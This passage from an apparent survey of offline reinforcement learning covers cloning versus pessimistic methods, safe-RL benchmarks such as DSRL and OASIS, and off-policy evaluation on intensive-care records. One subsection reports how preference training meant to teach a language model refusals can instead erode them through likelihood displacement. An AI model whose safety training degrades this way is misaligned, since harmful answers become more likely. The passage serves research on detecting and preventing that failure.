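An early practical comparison, *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, concluded in 2020 that a dataset needs both variety and examples of high returns, and that cloning remained a strong competitor. The 2022 comparison by Kumar and colleagues, which the first section introduced, gives bounds that show when each method should win. For tasks in which an episode's return is at most 1, such as those that simply succeed or fail, the shortfalls from the best possible return are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

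$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic offline learning: } \sqrt{\frac{C\,S\,H}{N}}+\frac{C\,S\,H}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of states, *H* the effective horizon, *N* the number of recorded lines and *C* the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and ten million lines, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning if the demonstrations match the optimal policy exactly (*C* = 1). If *C* is 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for offline learning barely changes. With a billion lines, the bound for offline learning falls to 0.01, but the bound for cloning is still 0.50 because cloning also copies the demonstrators' mistakes.

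Even demonstrators who never make a mistake can produce a *C* above 1 if the policy starts its episodes in different places from them, as a delivery robot would after moving to a new depot. In a medium-sized simulated maze, varying the starting points increased the lead of a tuned version of CQL over cloning from 3 to 12 percentage points, although the same expert supplied the data.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether imperfect demonstrations can be more useful than perfect ones. They used simulated robot-arm tasks of increasing length and datasets of equal size. The imperfect demonstrations came from a scripted expert with errors added, and included failed attempts. The table gives the success rates.

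| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL without tuning, expert data | CQL with tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

A cloned policy would copy the failures, but CQL can compare them with the successes. The noisy attempts also include recoveries from states that a perfect expert never enters. The tuning used only recorded data, and without it CQL was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. On other tasks the advantage was small or absent. In a large maze with expert data, cloning reached the goal in about 5 per cent of attempts and CQL in none.

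Errors in the data are easier to study when researchers know the best action in every state. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) generate artificial tasks where this is known in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*. They score a policy by how close its actions are to the best ones. A perfect policy scores 1, and a policy that ignores the state can score 0.75. Each of their datasets has 50,000 lines from a policy that blends the best action with a wrong one.

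In the simplest task, cloning and IQL both scored almost 1 on flawless data. At the highest noise level, the recorded behaviour scored 0.84. Cloning matched it and IQL reached 0.91, but IQL had no such advantage at low noise. In the most complicated task, both methods scored only about 0.80 on flawless data, barely better than a policy that ignores the state. Pleiss and colleagues think that 50,000 lines were too few for such a complicated rule. A policy trained on a perfect driver's log could fail in the same way if good driving depends on many details and the log shows each of them only a few times.

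### Tests in unfamiliar environments

These experiments all test the policy in the environment that produced the data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) instead used 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. They recorded play on 200 levels of each game and tested the learned policies on 100 others. With a million steps of expert data, cloning beat BCQ, CQL, IQL and two transformer-based methods. An agent trained by trial and error on the same 200 levels did better than all of them.

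Cloning still beat the offline methods on new levels when Mediratta and colleagues used worse training data from many levels, with half the play coming from an agent that scored half as much as the expert. Kumar and colleagues' results might suggest that worse data would put the offline methods ahead. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with similarly mixed data, the offline methods matched or beat cloning in most games.

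On the mixed data, scores dropped by a similar amount from familiar to new levels for all methods, so cloning does not seem to generalise better. It scored higher on the new levels mainly because it had also learned the familiar ones better. The offline methods had trouble fitting such varied data, as they did with data from several tasks in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

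Adding levels helped every method, whereas adding more play from the same levels did not. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) also found that varied demonstrations were more useful for generalisation than nearly perfect ones. In that experiment, however, the program imitated the demonstrations before and during trial-and-error training, instead of learning only from a fixed dataset. For driving, these results suggest that a thousand hours of data from a hundred roads would be more useful than ten thousand hours from one road.

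Poor results can come from wrong value estimates, a poor method of turning values into a policy, or a policy that fails in new states. Park and colleagues separated the first two causes by varying how much data went into learning the values and how much into learning the policy. On exploration data for a simulated running robot, keeping IQL's values but replacing weighted copying with training towards high Q-values raised the score from 71 to 101. With a simpler method that estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, the same change raised the score from 78 to 131. On a standard Hopper dataset, the change made no real difference (53 and 52).

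Varied data therefore helps less if the last step of training only copies from it. Park and colleagues recommend that anyone able to collect new data aim for broad coverage and use a method that takes full advantage of the learned values. Even then, errors in new states, which they identified as a major limit, would remain a concern. These errors are also hard to detect in advance because the recorded data contains no such states for checking the policy.

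### Reweighting an unbalanced dataset

When nobody can collect more data, engineers can still change how much each line counts in training. The simplest way is to clone only the episodes with the highest returns. This can remove mistakes but leaves less data, and Kumar and colleagues' bounds show the trade-off. In the example with ten million lines and a *C* of 1.01, suppose that keeping the best tenth of the data removes every mistake. The bound for cloning falls from 0.51 to 0.10. It would be 0.01 with ten million mistake-free lines, but only a million are left.

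Filtering by return has a serious weakness when some situations are harder than others. The highest-return entry of the random driver's six is coasting at a long gap, and a clone trained on that entry alone would coast at short gaps too. In a hospital, the same filter would favour records of patients who were never very ill. IQL's weighted copying avoids this by comparing each action's result with the usual result in the same state, so gentle braking at a short gap gets a high weight even though it has a lower return than coasting on an empty road. The comparison depends on learned values, which may be wrong where data is scarce.

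Engineers can also change the balance between situations. In the four-state example above, a log with a 70 per cent share leads to the wrong action in both states. Counting each action-1 line from the second state 70/30 (about 2.3) times restores the balance to 50 per cent and makes both choices correct. However, the right balance is hard to identify. In this example, a share of 60 per cent is too high and 40 per cent is too low, and nobody could find the narrow range between them without knowing the true values.

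Larger weights do not create new information. Suppose a log has 990 lines from dry roads and 10 from wet ones, and engineers give both groups equal total weight. Each wet line then counts 99 times. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(990\times1+10\times99)^2}{990\times1^2+10\times99^2}\approx 40$$

After reweighting, the thousand lines estimate an average over both groups about as precisely as 40 equally weighted lines would. If one of the ten wet-road drivers was lucky, that lucky result also counts 99 times. Reweighting can help a learner use rare lines that are correct and informative, but it can't supply a combination that is missing from the data.

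### Judging a dataset before training

A score that predicted the result of training would let engineers judge their data without deploying a policy. Van Remmerden and colleagues tested three candidate scores on their scheduling datasets and on altered versions of the dispatching-rule data, comparing each score's ranking of the datasets with the ranking by excess time. Coverage had a rank correlation of −0.95 with excess time, so broader data went with better schedules. Trajectory quality had a correlation of only 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few datasets.

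The remaining score was the distance from a near-optimal schedule's decisions to the ten most similar decisions in the data. A small distance should mean that the data covers good behaviour well. The correlation of 0.58 was in the expected direction but also compatible with chance. This score is closer to what the theory in the third section requires, since a pessimistic learner needs data only along a good policy's path. However, calculating it takes a near-optimal schedule for comparison, which the team obtained by keeping the best of 1,000 attempts, and that is impossible with a real patient.

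Of the other scores, TQ needs an expert's average return and SACo needs a suitable reference dataset. When measurements are continuous, SACo counts almost every log entry as distinct, so a data centre's log of a thousand nearly identical nights would have the same SACo as a log of a thousand different ones.

No single dataset score suits every learning method. Coverage predicted the results of a pessimistic method in scheduling, but Schweighofer and colleagues found that cloning depends on quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests starting with cloning or IQL for expert data and with CQL or a pessimistic model for random data. It describes logs from working communication networks as safe but conservative. For these, it suggests IQL or a version of TD3 that stays near the recorded actions, followed by further training by trial and error, which operators of safety-critical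 systems most want to avoid.

### What the simulators leave out

Programs generated most of the behaviour in these datasets, and their mistakes follow simple rules. A noisy expert that acts at random a fifth of the time does so in every kind of state, so the learner can compare alternatives almost everywhere. People's mistakes cluster when they are tired, rushed or facing something unusual. In routine situations, trained staff may all follow the same protocol, so their records contain no alternatives. Mediratta and colleagues included 452 human sessions on a simulated shopping site, where cloning again did best, but a shopper's choices have little in common with a nurse's.

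Simulated tasks also tend to keep the same rules throughout data collection and testing, whereas real equipment wears out and operators change their procedures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy for drones or communication networks may exploit traces of old operating procedures instead of learning a stable rule. If a plant replaces a valve halfway through a log, the earlier entries no longer describe the current equipment. SACo would still count those entries in full, and a learner would see the same action lead to two different results with no explanation.

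These experiments also do not show how well the scores work when a confounder is hidden, because simulators usually record every variable that matters. The records in the previous section's drug example would score well on coverage and fairly well on average outcome, but a reward-based learner trained on them would still withhold a drug that saves lives.

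## Experiments on learning safety limits from fixed data

Constrained methods count safety violations as a cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for every second a car spends too close to the vehicle ahead. They look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit κ:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)\big]\le\kappa$$

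Here τ is an episode, and *R*(τ) and *C*(τ) are its total reward and total cost.

A common approach trains a policy to maximise reward minus a penalty λ for each safety violation. The penalty rises while the policy's violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it. A program that learns by trial and error can count its violations, but an offline program has to estimate them from the dataset. Suppose the limit is 20 violations and a policy commits 60, but the estimate is 15. The penalty then falls to zero, and training continues as if there were no limit.

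### Too few violations or too many

Cost estimates also depend on what the dataset covers. Suppose a violation means a gap of less than 5 metres, and a log of 10,000 careful journeys contains no gap below 12 metres. Every cost in the log is zero, so a network that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly. The network cannot learn from this log whether the limit is 5 metres or 1.

Suppose hurried test drivers break the limit in 9,950 of 10,000 journeys. The log shows clearly where violations begin, but only 50 journeys show how to avoid them. Methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour will tend to copy the violations.

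Underestimating cost is dangerous in the same way as overestimating return, so a pessimistic method has to raise its estimates of uncertain costs. If it raises them too far, doing nothing appears to be the safest policy.

### The DSRL benchmark

The standard test for these methods is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It has 38 datasets with over 75,000 episodes from three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has similar tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

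For each task, the team trained several policies by trial and error under different cost limits. They plotted each recorded episode by its total cost and reward, then removed episodes from crowded parts of the plot. The resulting datasets span cautious to reckless behaviour, a wide range that a hospital or a car fleet could not deliberately collect.

DSRL divides a policy's cost by the limit, so a normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe. Liu and colleagues tested seven methods, training each under three cost limits with three random seeds. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average normalised cost was 1 or less.

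| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Total (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe: clones only episodes within the limit | 17 | 6 | 8 | 31 |
| CDT: predicts actions from a requested reward and cost | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| CPQ: uses pessimistic reward and cost estimates | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| BEAR-Lag: stays near the data and puts a price on cost | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
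| BCQ-Lag: adds a price on cost to BCQ | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| COptiDICE: reweights the recorded behaviour to meet the limit | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| BC-All: clones everything | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

BC-Safe, the simplest safety method, stayed within the limit most often. It needs no cost estimates for new behaviour, but it needs enough safe episodes to copy, and it usually earned less reward than CDT. Some of the other successes mean little, such as CPQ staying within the limit on all nine driving tasks, because its average normalised reward there was −0.06, so its cars hardly made any progress. On four of the other tasks, no method stayed within the limit.

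Most methods exceeded the safety limit on Safety-Gymnasium's circle tasks, while several stayed within it on nearly identical tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes make training easier. They also tuned every method by running its policies in the simulator, so the table shows better results than an engineer could expect with only logged data.

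The team then varied the amount of data, and most methods incurred lower costs with more of it. The team also removed the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of a dataset, leaving a "tempting" dataset in which high rewards came mainly with high costs. Policies trained on such data for the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks were usually less safe. This is a coverage problem that adding safe, successful episodes would correct.

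The team also introduced a bias by relabelling up to 10 per cent of high-cost episodes as if they had earned a high reward at low cost. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward then fell sharply and its cost rose. Collecting more data with the same labelling errors would not solve this problem.

### Generating safer data

In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) try to repair tempting datasets before training. They first tested reweighting, which gives safe and rewarding episodes more influence. Reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but not on a tempting dataset, which had too few such episodes.

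OASIS therefore generates new ones:

1. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, learns to produce short sequences of states with a requested reward and cost.
2. The team requests sequences with low cost and high reward. The model produces them by combining parts of recorded episodes.
3. A second model works out which action would lead from each state to the next, and two others estimate the reward and cost.
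4. BCQ-Lag trains on the generated data.

The researchers tested OASIS on tempting datasets for six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 20. Normalised costs ranged from 1.96 to 5.19 when BCQ-Lag was trained on the original data, and from 0.02 to 0.89 when it was trained on OASIS data. None of the eight comparison methods stayed within the limit on all six tasks. However, OASIS sometimes reduced reward sharply. For example, the normalised reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13 on a task where a drone has to fly fast.

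Some failures also do not show in the averages. On one task, the normalised cost had a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.59 over three training runs. Three values with that mean and spread cannot all be below the limit of 1, so at least one run broke it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding all violations remains difficult when the demonstrations are imperfect.

OASIS can make better use of scarce safe behaviour, but its generated costs come from a model trained on the same tempting dataset. If the original log contains no sign that a manoeuvre is dangerous, the model will probably label it as safe. The quality of the generator also matters. When an older kind of generative model was used with the same requests, BCQ-Lag met the limit on only one of the six tasks.

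### Choosing rewards within a safe set

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LSPC, a method that keeps the original data. LSPC first learns what safe actions look like, then searches among them for rewarding ones.

The first step uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each action into a short code and reconstruct the action from the code and the state. Training gives each recorded action a weight of

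$$e^{\lambda\left(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)\right)}$$

where $Q_c$ is the action's expected future cost, $V_c$ is a cautious estimate of the usual future cost in that state, and λ here controls how strongly the weights favour low costs. With λ = 1 and a usual cost of 5, an action with an expected cost of 2 has a weight of about 20, and one with an expected cost of 8 has a weight of 0.05. The codes nearest zero therefore come to represent mostly low-cost actions. Another network then looks for the code that brings the most reward, but it may only choose codes between −ε and ε. A smaller ε makes the policy more cautious.

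Koirala and colleagues report results for 28 of the 38 DSRL tasks, and the reward-seeking version of LSPC was within the limit on all of them. The ten missing tasks include three of the four on which every original DSRL method failed. On the driving tasks, the reward-seeking version's average normalised reward was 0.72, compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe and 0.42 for CDT. On two tasks where a car has to press buttons, LSPC was safe but its reward was slightly below zero.

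The paper also proves a limit on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed κ:

$$\sqrt{2}\,C_m\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step. $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ limit how far the autoencoder's safe policy may differ from the learned policy and from the best possible policy. With a $C_m$ of 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ both at 0.01, the formula allows an excess of about 2,800, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. Both limits would have to be around a billionth to guarantee an excess of no more than 1. The theorem shows what the error depends on, but the evidence that LSPC is safe comes from the simulator.

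### Later methods

Several newer methods change what engineers have to supply. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten high-reward episodes, ten safe ones and a large unlabelled dataset, without reward or cost labels in training. It met the safety limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of DSRL. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single policy that can adapt to different cost limits without retraining, which would help an operator whose safety rules vary between sites.

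*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects safe training data and certifies the selection when the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise, it returns a cautious selection and marks it as uncertified, which could prompt a plant operator to collect more data. The other methods in this section produce a policy even when the dataset can't support a safe one.

Published scores can depend on how researchers choose the final policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that researchers had trained an earlier method for a million steps, tested its policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported the best result, which amounts to choosing among about 50 policies.

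### Limits that must hold at every step

A limit on average cost allows occasional episodes that far exceed it. A policy with zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 190 in the tenth meets a limit of 20, because its average is 19. Such a limit may be suitable when the cost measures wear on a machine, but not when it measures collisions.

A stricter requirement is that no step may violate the constraint. A policy then has to avoid states from which a violation is inevitable, as well as the violations themselves. At 24 m/s on a wet road that allows braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 48 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a stationary lorry, it has not yet violated anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. To identify such states, researchers use a function *h* that is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise, and calculate

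$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

This is the highest constraint value reached during the episode under the policy that keeps that maximum as low as possible. If it is positive, no policy starting from *s* can avoid a violation.

Careful data collection can hide these states. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robot recordings that a supervisor stops just before a collision. The last recorded state is labelled safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

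Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, adds knowledge that the log lacks. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a cautious cost function. If a few recorded violations are available, the function is meant to flag all of them and no more than a limited share of the safe data. A model of the robot's movements, learned from the log, then simulates what might have happened next to produce violations for training. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe training data, the researchers report safety improvements of more than 400 per cent when they added PROCO to existing methods.

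This can help with hazards that someone knows how to describe, but it depends on a movement model that must predict collisions after training mostly on safe motion. The supporting theory also assumes that once a violation becomes inevitable, it follows within a fixed number of steps, and *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) assumes that this happens fairly soon. Both assumptions are reasonable for a car that is about to crash, but less so for a drug that slowly damages the kidneys.

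Even papers on methods designed to enforce safety at every step often report only average costs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains a policy using the safety of individual states but tests it under the DSRL rule, with 20 episodes for each of three training runs. Even if all 60 episodes were free of violations, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of one episode in 20 on the true violation rate.

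### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Some offline policies behave safely without a cost signal, even when their rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on standard datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. Their main method was ATAC, which evaluates a policy using the least favourable values that still fit the data reasonably well.

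In a dataset of mediocre behaviour by the one-legged Hopper robot, episodes lasted 457 steps on average, ending when the robot fell or reached the 1,000-step limit. Policies trained on this data with ATAC lasted about 808 steps using the true rewards, and almost the full 1,000 using zero or reversed rewards. The next table gives scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

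| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | ATAC, true rewards | ATAC, zero rewards | ATAC, reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixture of policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

In the first dataset, episodes end early when the robot falls, so longer episodes have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. Pessimistic training benefits from this bias because a fall takes the robot outside the recorded states, and the method assumes the worst about states that aren't in the data.

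Suppose the reversed reward is −1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a pessimistic method assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data. Hopping forever is worth −100. Falling after 50 steps is worth about −160, with −39.5 from those steps and −121 from leaving the data. The policy therefore keeps hopping although every step is penalised. A program trained by trial and error would soon learn that falling ends the penalties. The policy also keeps moving forward, probably because the log contains few examples of standing still.

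Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem: maximise whatever reward the data contains while limiting visits to states and actions outside the data. The reward hardly matters if staying within the data always leads to good behaviour.

In the other two rows of the table, this condition is weaker or absent. The mixed Hopper data allows both good and bad ways of staying upright, so the policy needs the true rewards to choose between them. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, has episodes of a fixed length, so there is no length bias. The results also depend on the method. On mediocre data from a two-legged walking robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the true rewards but only 2.0 with zero rewards.

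These policies depended partly on the true reward, because the team used true scores from the simulator to tune the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward.

In a more direct safety test, the team deleted every line with a violation from 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and trained ATAC on the rest with the true rewards. ATAC met the limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method in DSRL for each task, excluding cloning, met it on seven. However, ATAC's cost on one circle task was almost six times the limit.

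A policy could meet the limit and still commit violations. Li and colleagues used a limit of about 34, which is equivalent to DSRL's earlier practice of averaging normalised costs over limits of 20, 40 and 80. A policy with a cost of 34 in every episode would count as safe even though it exceeded the strictest of those limits by 70 per cent. In theory, a policy trained only on safe states should rarely leave them, but these policies still accumulated costs, so the practical methods did not match the theory.

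### When staying in the data is dangerous

The same mechanism can favour unsafe behaviour if safe choices end the recording early. Suppose 100 drivers meet thick fog on a 30-minute route. Sixty pull over after five minutes, and their recorders switch off with the engine. The other 40 drive on; 36 complete the route and four crash after 15 minutes.

If all rewards are zero and a pessimistic method subtracts 1 for each of the 30 minutes that has no data, pulling over scores −25. Driving on scores −15 in one case out of ten and 0 in the rest, an average of −1.5. The learned policy therefore drives on, and 10 per cent of its journeys end in a crash, compared with 4 per cent for the recorded drivers. Ten times as many recordings would give the same scores.

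Adding a correct penalty for crashes may not be enough. With a penalty of 100, continuing to drive averages −11.5, which is still better than the −25 for pulling over. The policy would pull over only if the penalty exceeded 235. Li and colleagues similarly warn that even the right reward may produce the wrong behaviour when the bias in the data conflicts with the user's intentions.

A better remedy is to record that a parked car stays parked. Pulling over then leads to a known state, scores 0 and becomes the preferred choice. Li and colleagues similarly marked success as a final state in robot-arm tasks. But if engineers also recorded that a wrecked car stays wrecked, crashing would carry no penalty for missing data. The team avoided this problem with the walking and hopping robots by deleting the recorded falls before training on the wrong rewards.

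Hospital data may contain the dangerous version of this bias. Patients who recover quickly leave intensive care, while those who remain seriously ill can have much longer records. A method that treats the end of a record as a move to a state outside the data could prefer treatments that prolong a patient's stay.

### Refusals learned from fixed pairs

Language models can also become less safe when they train on a fixed dataset meant to make them safer. In direct preference optimisation, each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but does not require the preferred response to become more likely.

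Suppose a model answers a harmful request with one refusal 40 per cent of the time and a slightly different refusal 30 per cent of the time. The dataset marks the first as preferred. Training could lower these probabilities to 20 and 3 per cent. The preferred refusal is now almost seven times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.3 times, so the training objective has improved. But the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 30 to 77 per cent, and these may include harmful answers.

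*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses makes the preferred responses less likely. In one experiment, training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The effect tends to arise when the two responses in a pair are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. The paper scores this similarity using the model's internal representations of the responses. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

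## Estimating a policy's safety from past records

In the simulator experiments above, researchers tested the finished policy by running it and counting its failures. A hospital can't do this, so it has to use records of patients its doctors treated by other rules to estimate how a new policy would perform. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

A safety estimate based on past records inherits their gaps and biases. Testing a policy on patients left out of its training data shows whether it has memorised that data, but doesn't reveal these gaps and biases, because the same doctors treated those patients.

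### Reweighting past patients

The oldest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The probability of a patient's whole history is the chance of the starting state, multiplied by the chance of each treatment and the chance of each response to it. Only the treatment probabilities depend on the policy. Dividing the history's probability under the new policy $\pi_e$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ therefore cancels everything else:

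$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the weighted average of the returns $G_i$ over *N* patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i$$

Averaged over many possible datasets, this estimate is exactly right if the doctors sometimes took each action the new policy might take, analysts know how often they did, and the recorded state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

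Any single estimate can still be far off. Suppose doctors give a drug with probability 0.5 at each of two decisions, and the new policy always gives it. A patient who got the drug both times has a weight of 4, and everyone else has a weight of 0. On average, two in every eight patients get the drug both times. If three of the eight in a dataset did, and all three survived, the estimated survival rate is 3 × 4 / 8, or 150 per cent.

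Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, this gives 12/12, or 100 per cent. The weighted estimate always lies within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient matches, the estimate equals that patient's outcome.

### How few records count

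Many learned policies always choose the same action in a given state. For such a policy, a record has a weight of zero if the doctor chose a different action even once. The table shows how many of 10,000 records match the policy at every step, depending on how often doctors chose the policy's action.

| Chance that a doctor chose the policy's action | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
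| 0.95 | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 |
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |

If each recorded decision has a 0.5 chance of matching the policy's choice, only about one in a million records of 20 decisions will match at every step, so a hospital with 10,000 such records will almost certainly have none.

The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, measures how much usable data remains after weighting, as with the driving log in the section on simulator experiments. It is 115 if the 115 matching records all have the same weight, and lower if their weights differ. With 99 records of weight 1 and one of weight 99, it is about 4, because a single patient has half the total weight.

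Analysts can estimate the rate of harm in the same way by replacing each patient's return with 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise. Even if none of the 115 matching patients came to harm, a true rate as high as 2.6 per cent would still be plausible under the rule of three.

### Predicting values instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) uses every record, including those that don't match. It works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the new policy's own next action instead of the best one. Analysts repeatedly fit a network so that

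$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

and then average the final Q-values over the patients' starting states. FQE needs no behaviour probabilities. It does need data on the states and actions that the new policy leads to, and a network that can represent their values.

Where that data is missing, FQE extrapolates. On the wet bend from the second section, it would use the network's high estimate for accelerating, and a policy that leaves the road would pass the evaluation. Weighted importance sampling would give no estimate because no record matches, which is at least a clear warning that the data is missing.

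*Doubly robust* estimation starts from FQE's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For each patient, it calculates

$$\hat V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t w_{0:t}\big[r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step *t*, and $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's actions. The term in square brackets is the model's prediction error at that step.

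Suppose a model predicts that 90 per cent of patients would survive if everyone got a drug. Doctors tossed a coin to decide whether each of 100 patients got the drug, and 40 of the 50 treated patients survived. The model predicted 45, which was five too many. Each treated patient has a weight of 2 because the chance of treatment was one half, so the correction is 2 × (−5)/100, or −10 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 80 per cent. If the model had predicted 80 per cent, the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights.

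With enough data, the estimate is therefore right if either the weights or the predicted values are right. When the weights are right, it can also vary much less than importance sampling, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows. But a hidden confounder makes both the weights and the predicted values wrong. In the earlier drug example, where severity was missing from the records, all these methods estimate that 33.6 per cent of patients would die if everyone got the drug. The true figure is 24 per cent, so agreement between estimators does not rule out confounding.

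### Tests where the true value is known

In a simulator, researchers can compare each estimate with the policy's actual performance. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) tests 33 estimators this way in eight environments, with each new policy run 10,000 times to find its true value. No estimator was consistently best. FQE came within 10 per cent of the best result in about 24 per cent of conditions, a method combining FQE with doubly robust estimation did so in 30 per cent, and the recommended form of weighted importance sampling did so in 5 per cent.

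Doubly robust estimates were sometimes worse than FQE alone, especially when outcomes were random or when the behaviour policy was unknown and data was limited. Doubly robust estimates had a clearer advantage when part of the state was hidden from the estimators. In the racing game Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no value-predicting method convincingly beat a plain average of the returns in the log.

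The difference between the two policies affected the accuracy of estimates at least as much as the length of the task did. Voloshin and colleagues started with a short task and two similar policies. They found that lengthening the task made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

Estimates are also more accurate when analysts know the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each action. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) estimated these probabilities from the logs. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and got more accurate results from importance sampling and doubly robust estimation. Online shops and music services can log these probabilities automatically,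 but a doctor's notes don't include the chance that the doctor would have done something else.

### What happens with hospital records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried several estimators on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, a learned policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

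On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly what the policy recommended throughout. Their stays lasted an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. An estimate from a learned model of the patients was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. Its estimate for that policy used only patients who had received neither, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with.

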